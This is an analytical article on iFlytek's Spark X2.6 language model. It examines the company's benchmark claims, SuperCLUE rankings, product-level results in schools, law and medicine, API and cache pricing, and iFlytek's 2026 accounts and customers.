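School exams no longer separate strong models very well. Even the small X2.5-4B averaged 133.4 out of 150 on five of the 2026 mathematics papers, by SparkLLM's own count. The exam also suits iFlytek, which has worked in education for more than twenty years and has products in over 60,000 schools. X2's result makes it plausible that the newer 293B model is near the top in school-level science, mathematics and Chinese writing. But the exam involves no programming or long tasks that use tools, so it barely tests the improvements iFlytek advertises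 for X2.6.

### What "comparable to leading systems" could mean

The Chinese wording of iFlytek's claim is weaker than the English. 界面 and Liu both use the verb *duibiao*, which can mean either that a model has reached a certain level or only that its developer is comparing it with that level. Even if the model matches the leaders on "several" benchmarks, it could still be well behind them overall.

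SuperCLUE's July 2026 ranking contains two examples of this. It covers 12 Chinese models and six areas, according to ITBear's *2026中文大模型测评* (2026). A dash means ITBear gives no leader or score.

| Area | Weight in the total | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 25% | Kimi-K3 | 75.79 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 18% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.95 |
| Scientific reasoning | 16% | Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro | 77.19 |
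| Following precise instructions | 16% | – | – |
| Avoiding invented facts | 16% | Qwen3.8-Max | – |
| Planning agent tasks | 9% | Qwen3.8-Max | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first overall with 71.48 points, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 70.68. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro came third with 65.95, though it led in science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best mathematics score but came fourth overall, almost six points behind Qwen3.8-Max.

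The order at the top also depends on the weights. If the total is a simple weighted average, Kimi-K3 would overtake Qwen3.8-Max once agentic coding counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter.

Chance also affects scores on small tests. In agentic coding, Kimi-K3 scored 75.79 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 68.42, which match 72 and 65 successes in 95 tasks, so SuperCLUE may have used only about 95 tasks. A seven-task gap could easily be luck. A developer can benefit from this by running many tests. If it has a one-in-five chance of matching the leader on any one test, it can expect to do so on four tests out of 20 and can then publish only those four.

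ITBear names seven of the 12 models, none of them a Spark model. If X2 was one of the other five, it scored no higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came fifth with 64.4. The ranking predates X2.5 and X2.6.

iFlytek can probably name several tests on which the 293B model matches the best, since X2 tied with a leading closed model on a broad exam. For coding and agent work it has given outsiders no comparable result.

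### Figures from schools, law and medicine

Liu also said at the festival that the model does better in real use than its public scores suggest, and gave state-owned companies, education, healthcare and judicial services as examples. His emphasis on real use suggests that the model may not lead the public tests.

He could still be right, because public tests leave out much of what matters in an office. In one festival demonstration, iFlytek's WinWork software responded to a supplier's price increase by recommending a substitute material, which was not the cheapest option, based on production plans, stock, quality and delivery times. A model could be good at this and mediocre at competition mathematics. Test scores usually leave out speed too, though some customers would accept a slightly weaker model that answers sooner. SuperCLUE put its top two models in a low-efficiency group, and Kimi-K3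 took three times as long to respond as the fastest model.

澎湃新闻 reports the following results for products in the areas where iFlytek is introducing X2.6 first.

| Area | Product | Reported result | Details not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Xingguang, which helps teachers prepare lessons | Rating of 4.7 from more than 14,000 teachers, against 4.0 for the best rival | Rating scale, choice of teachers, name of the rival |
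| Law | Xiaofa, an assistant for legal work | Efficiency of handling cases up by more than 45% | Baseline, number of cases, error rate |
| Medicine | An online service for medical images | Quality control of scans better than a panel of experts | Any figure |

These results are for whole products, and the language model is only one part of each. A teacher who rates Xingguang is also rating its templates, animations and ease of use. Xiaofa combines X2.6 with a separate legal model, so a gain in efficiency cannot be attributed to X2.6 alone.

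A bigger problem is that iFlytek presented these figures on the day it released X2.6. Unless the teachers and lawyers had early access, most of them must have used products that ran on an older Spark model. In that case, the figures would support the claim that iFlytek makes good products, but they would not measure X2.6's performance.

With 14,000 ratings, chance could shift the average by only about 0.02 points, but a large sample does not correct for who chose to answer. For example, if half of all users would give five points and the other half three, the true average would be 4.0. The published average would be 4.7 if the satisfied half were six times as likely to respond. That would be a strong bias, but it is possible if iFlytek mainly asked enthusiastic regular users. If different teachers rated the rival product, the gap of 0.7 could also reflect differences between the two groups.

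The 45% figure for legal work could mean two things. If lawyers handle 45% more cases in the same time, a case that used to take ten hours now takes 6.9. If the time per case has fallen by 45%, the same case takes 5.5 hours, and lawyers can handle 82% more cases. Either saving could shrink if lawyers have to check the output for invented laws or missed evidence, and the report does not mention whether iFlytek counted that time.

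Making individuals faster does not necessarily make a firm more productive, as iFlytek itself argues when promoting WinWork. 澎湃新闻 cites a McKinsey report in which AI makes 80% of individuals more efficient but only 6% of companies see a significant business benefit. For example, a law office might finish its drafts sooner but still wait just as long for a court date.

### How to test the claim about real use

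Liu's claim compares measures that have no common unit, such as benchmark scores and teachers' ratings. It can be tested if it means that the 293B model ranks higher against its rivals in real work than on public tests. iFlytek would then have to publish both rankings, and the benchmark scores needed for one of them are missing.

For the other half, testers could put X2.6 and a rival model into the same product, with the same documents, search functions and instructions. Otherwise they would again be comparing products. An outside group should choose the tasks from ordinary work, because iFlytek knows where its model is strong. For contract review, experienced lawyers could first agree on the risks in each contract. Other lawyers would then correct each model's review without knowing which model wrote it, and the testers would record missed risks, false alarms and correction time.

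Such a test has to be fairly large. If the rival found the main risk in 75% of contracts and X2.6 found it in 80%, the testers would need about 1,100 contracts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer if both models reviewed the same contracts. A win would apply only to contract review, so iFlytek would need separate tests for schools, hospitals and state-owned companies.

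Xingguang would be an easier place to start because it already has thousands of users. For a few weeks, iFlytek could randomly send half of the teachers' requests to X2.6 and half to a rival such as GLM-5.2, whose open weights it could run on its own servers. If the teachers rated each result without knowing which model produced it, the difference in average ratings would come from the models, since the rest of the product would be the same.

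## Prices and iFlytek's finances

iFlytek has published no comparable test scores for the 293B model, but it does publish prices. On release day, 吕 found a price on its website of 0.9 yuan per million input tokens, 0.08 yuan if they are already in the cache, and 3.6 yuan per million output tokens. These prices included a 40% discount, so the full prices are 1.5 yuan for input and 6 yuan for output. The table adds the prices of X2.5 in yuan per million tokens.

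| Model and price | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2.6, October, 40% off | 0.90 | 0.08 | 3.60 |
| X2.6, full price | 1.50 | about 0.13 | 6.00 |
| X2.5, at launch in September | 1.60 | 0.24 | 6.00 |
| X2.5, October, 70% off | 0.96 | 0.14 | 3.60 |
| X2.5, full price | 3.20 | about 0.47 | 12.00 |

X2.5 and X2.6 cost the same for output in October, although X2.5's full price was twice as high. iFlytek probably sold X2.5 at half price from the start, because the launch prices in IT Home's September bulletin are half the full prices implied by the October discount. X2.6's full output price is therefore no lower than what X2.5 customers paid in September.

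The price of cached input fell more sharply. A cached token cost about 15% of the normal input price on X2.5 and costs about 9% on X2.6. This fits iFlytek's claim of a better cache, but the company could also have cut the price without its own costs falling.

The October discount was temporary, and 吕 gives no end date. A customer charged the full price in December pays two-thirds more than on release day.

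### Prices of other models

The next table converts dollar prices at an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar. A dash means the source gives no price for cached input.

| Model | Date of price | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | December 2026 | 28 | 1.40 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | May 2026 | 6.65 | – | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba), up to 256K tokens | April 2026 | 2 | – | 12 |
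| Qwen3.6-Plus, longer prompts | April 2026 | 8 | – | 48 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | November 2026 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 3.50 |

The Gemini prices come from the blog of the programmer Simon Willison, who notes that they were due to double on 1 December. The Kimi and Qwen prices are older. The Kimi prices come from *kimi-k2.6* (2026) on the price-comparison site Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise, and the Qwen prices come from *Qwen3.6-Plus* by the reseller xairouter. Both developers have since released newer models, so these two rows are only a rough guide.

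X2.6 is cheap even at full price. The price gap with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus is widest for prompts of more than 256,000 tokens, for which Alibaba charges four times as much as for short ones. 吕 mentions no such surcharge for X2.6.

Inkling 2 Mini is much smaller, with 26 billion parameters and the equivalent of 5.4 billion used per token, according to the reseller Venice's *Models* (2026). The 293B model needs more than five times as much arithmetic per token, yet its discounted prices for new input and output are almost the same as Inkling 2 Mini's.

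A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task, because some models write far more tokens than others to reach the same result. 界面 cites an August Gartner report predicting that companies' total AI costs will keep rising because complex workflows use up the savings from cheaper tokens.

### What the cache does to a bill

At the October prices, a customer with a cache hit rate of *h* pays this much per million input tokens:

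0.08*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*) yuan

This is about 0.12 yuan at iFlytek's reported hit rate of 95.7%, and about 0.38 yuan, more than three times as much, at the earlier rate of 63%.

Cached input can make up most of an agent's bill. In the earlier example of a 100-step agent, the model receives about 12.6 million input tokens, of which 250,000 are new, and writes 50,000. The table gives the cost of the job in yuan, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens and all repeated input is read from the cache.

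| Model and price | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2.6, October | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| X2.6, full price | 0.38 | 1.65 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| X2.5, October | 0.24 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 2.15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, December | 7.00 | 17.33 | 7.00 | 31.33 |

X2.6 does this job for 35% less than X2.5 did in the same month, although both models charge the same price for output. Nearly all of the saving comes from cached input. The much larger price gap with Gemini matters only if X2.6 can also finish the job. If it fails, an hour of an engineer's time for repairs costs more than using either model.

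Even if iFlytek measured the 95.7% hit rate correctly, a customer's own rate can be far from it, because an average over all tokens mostly reflects the heaviest users. Small customers may have lower hit rates because they ask unrelated questions or return after the system has deleted their text from the cache. Suppose one company runs agents that send 95 million tokens with a hit rate of 98%, and a hundred small customers together send 5 million with a hit rate of 50%. The average is 95.6%, but the small customers pay 0.49 yuan per million input tokens, about four times what they would pay at a 95.7% hit rate.

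For explicit caching, where the customer chooses what to store, Alibaba charges 125% of the normal input price to create the cache and 10% for each later use, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*. Caching therefore raises the cost of a text that the customer sends only once, but a text sent twice costs 135% of the normal price for a single use instead of 200%. 吕 lists no storage fee for X2.6.

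### The accounts for 2026

iFlytek published its results for the first three quarters on 19 October, three days before the release. The 2026 figures below follow 吕 (2026), in *科大讯飞Q3营收增长接近8%，高研发投入下扣非仍亏损*, and those for 2025 come mostly from the company's own filing, *2025 年第三季度报告* (2025). The research expense for 2025 is calculated from the growth rate.

| January to September, in yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
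|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.99 billion | 18.19 billion |
| Net profit | −66.7 million | 21.9 million |
| Net profit without one-off items | −338 million | −763 million |
| Research expense | about 3.19 billion | 3.85 billion |
| Cash flow from operations | 123 million | 264 million |

This was iFlytek's first net profit for the period in three years, according to 凤凰网's *3年来第一次，科大讯飞前三季度净利同比扭亏！* (2026). The profit came from one-off items, mainly 471 million yuan in government grants and 370 million in gains on financial assets. Together, one-off items added 785 million yuan after deducting tax and minority owners' shares. iFlytek attributes the gains on financial assets largely to the public listings of two companies in which it holds shares. Excluding one-off items, iFlytek's loss more than doubled.

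Research expense grew by about 660 million yuan, while this loss widened by 425 million. iFlytek attributes the third-quarter loss to its commitment to technology it controls itself. Part of the extra research money must have gone into adapting software to Chinese chips, but developing a new model is expensive on any hardware.

Total research spending was higher than the expense in the table. iFlytek reported more than 3 billion yuan in its half-year report and more than 1.7 billion for the third quarter, for a total of at least 4.7 billion. The difference is presumably development spending that iFlytek records as an asset and expenses in later years.

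The nine-month figures also make a normal year look worse than it is. Schools and public bodies often plan projects in the first half and carry them out later, so iFlytek earns most of its profit at the end of the year. Excluding one-off items, iFlytek lost 338 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025 but made a profit of 264 million for the full year, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). An equally good fourth quarter in 2026 would still leave a loss of about 160 million yuan for the year.

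### Low costs or a subsidy?

Model APIs and hosting brought in 385 million yuan in 2025, or 1.4% of iFlytek's revenue. Not all of this came from Spark, because iFlytek's hosting platform also offers more than 50 open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. iFlytek spent about 5.4 billion yuan on research that year, 14 times its revenue from APIs and hosting. Much of that spending went into products other than language models, but API customers' payments do not cover the cost of developing the models they use.

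吕 reports that revenue from the business rose by 263% in 2025 and by about 70% in the first half of 2026. Use seems to have grown far faster. By the end of March 2026, outside developers were using about 43 times as many tokens per day on iFlytek's platform as a year earlier. If that increase and the 70% revenue growth describe roughly the same business, revenue per token fell by about 96%. The periods and customers do not match exactly, but the fall would be steep even if this estimate were far off.

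Whether the price covers the cost of running the model depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. If a card performs 112 trillion useful operations per second, the optimistic figure from the training estimate, it can process about 6.7 million new input tokens an hour. At 0.9 yuan per million, it earns 6 yuan an hour if nothing is cached. At a cache hit rate of 95.7%, it earns about 18 yuan an hour, because the customer also pays for cached tokens, which the card does not have to process. These figures leave out generating answers, the cost of storage and the extra attention work in long texts.

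iFlytek has set aside 2.4 billion yuan from a share sale for a computing platform, according to a company notice in the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026). If that bought 10,000 cards with their servers, and they lasted five years, each card would cost roughly 5.5 yuan an hour before electricity and staff. At the October price, revenue from new input alone would barely cover the hardware cost even if the cards were never idle. Revenue from heavily cached agent work could cover it with the cards busy less than half of the time.

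The low prices could therefore reflect low running costs, if the cache works as well as iFlytek claims. The company doesn't report a profit margin for its model API. Its open platform had a gross margin of 19.36% in 2025, compared with 55.11% for education products. But APIs and hosting made up only about 6% of the platform's revenue, so the platform's margin is a poor guide to theirs.

iFlytek funds development from its other products and from investors, with help from the state. The 471 million yuan in grants for the first nine months exceeded API revenue for all of 2025. Those grants may be tied to particular research projects, so this does not necessarily mean that the government subsidizes low token prices. The state also helped fund the share sale that raised 4 billion yuan in April. A national AI investment fund bought over a fifth of the new shares for about 850 million yuan, and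 the 14 buyers included a second state fund, for technology with both military and civilian uses.

### Who buys a model for its hardware

Most of iFlytek's institutional customers commission a project or buy a finished product that contains a model, rather than buying tokens from a price list. In 2025 iFlytek won tenders for language-model projects worth 2.32 billion yuan, six times its API revenue. It cites an outside count in which this was more than the next five companies combined. iFlytek can receive the money from such tenders over several years. The revenue figures below are from the annual report.

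| Customers | Business line | Revenue in 2025 (yuan) | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, education authorities, parents | Education | 8.97 billion | Marking machines in more than 3,000 schools |
| Telecom operators | Telecom | 1.94 billion | Call summaries, customer service |
| State-owned and other large firms | Corporate AI | 859 million | Reviewing bids for China Energy |
| Hospitals and clinics | Healthcare | 858 million | Diagnostic assistant in over 77,000 local clinics |
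| Courts and other legal authorities | Justice | 713 million | Drafting documents for prosecutors in Anhui |

Chinese hardware matters most to public bodies and state-owned firms, which the Chinese government has pressed for years to replace foreign technology under a policy known as *xinchuang*. The clearest example in the annual report is PipeChina, the state company that runs the country's main oil and gas pipelines. iFlytek built it a "fully domestic" model platform, a description that would hardly fit a model dependent on Nvidia cards. The platform has 29 applications for tasks such as answering tax questions and drafting documents.

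For other customers, the chips probably matter less than how well the product works. China Education News reports that a marking machine can grade a class's homework in as little as five minutes, which a teacher would value whatever chip it ran on. In a court in Shenzhen, two clerks using iFlytek's transcription software can do work that used to take ten. A court may still require Chinese hardware before it considers a product, but iFlytek then has to win on the product's performance.

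Public-sector demand has also been weak, despite iFlytek's use of domestic hardware. Revenue from government customers fell by 2.65% in the first half of 2026 and by 2.39% in the third quarter. The company attributes the third-quarter fall to its retreat from "smart city" projects, while education and healthcare each grew by at least 20%, according to 第一财经's *科大讯飞：前三季度净利润2188.72万元 同比增长132.83%* (2026). iFlytek also has difficulty collecting payment. At the end of September, customers owed it 17.8 billion yuan, almost as much as its revenue for the previous nine months.

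China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, is iFlytek's largest shareholder, with 9.65%, and bought goods and services worth 1.13 billion yuan from it in 2025. Because China Mobile also benefits as a shareholder when iFlytek does well, its orders are weaker evidence than other customers' orders that iFlytek's products can win in an open market.

These customers came to iFlytek before X2.6 existed. China Energy's system had handled more than 210,000 projects by August, according to 中财网's *科大讯飞中标能源AI项目 验证AI闭环落地机遇* (2026), a summary of a stockbroker's note. iFlytek can move these customers to the new model, but it has not announced how many have switched or how many tokens X2.6 processes.

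In November, a broker described the commercial benefit of X2.6 in education and healthcare as still to come, according to 中财网's *科大讯飞星火2.6落地 教育医疗B端放量驱动盈利拐点* (2026). iFlytek's latest accounts end on 30 September, three weeks before the release. The first accounts to include any revenue from X2.6 will be the full-year accounts for 2026, which iFlytek must publish by the end of April 2027.
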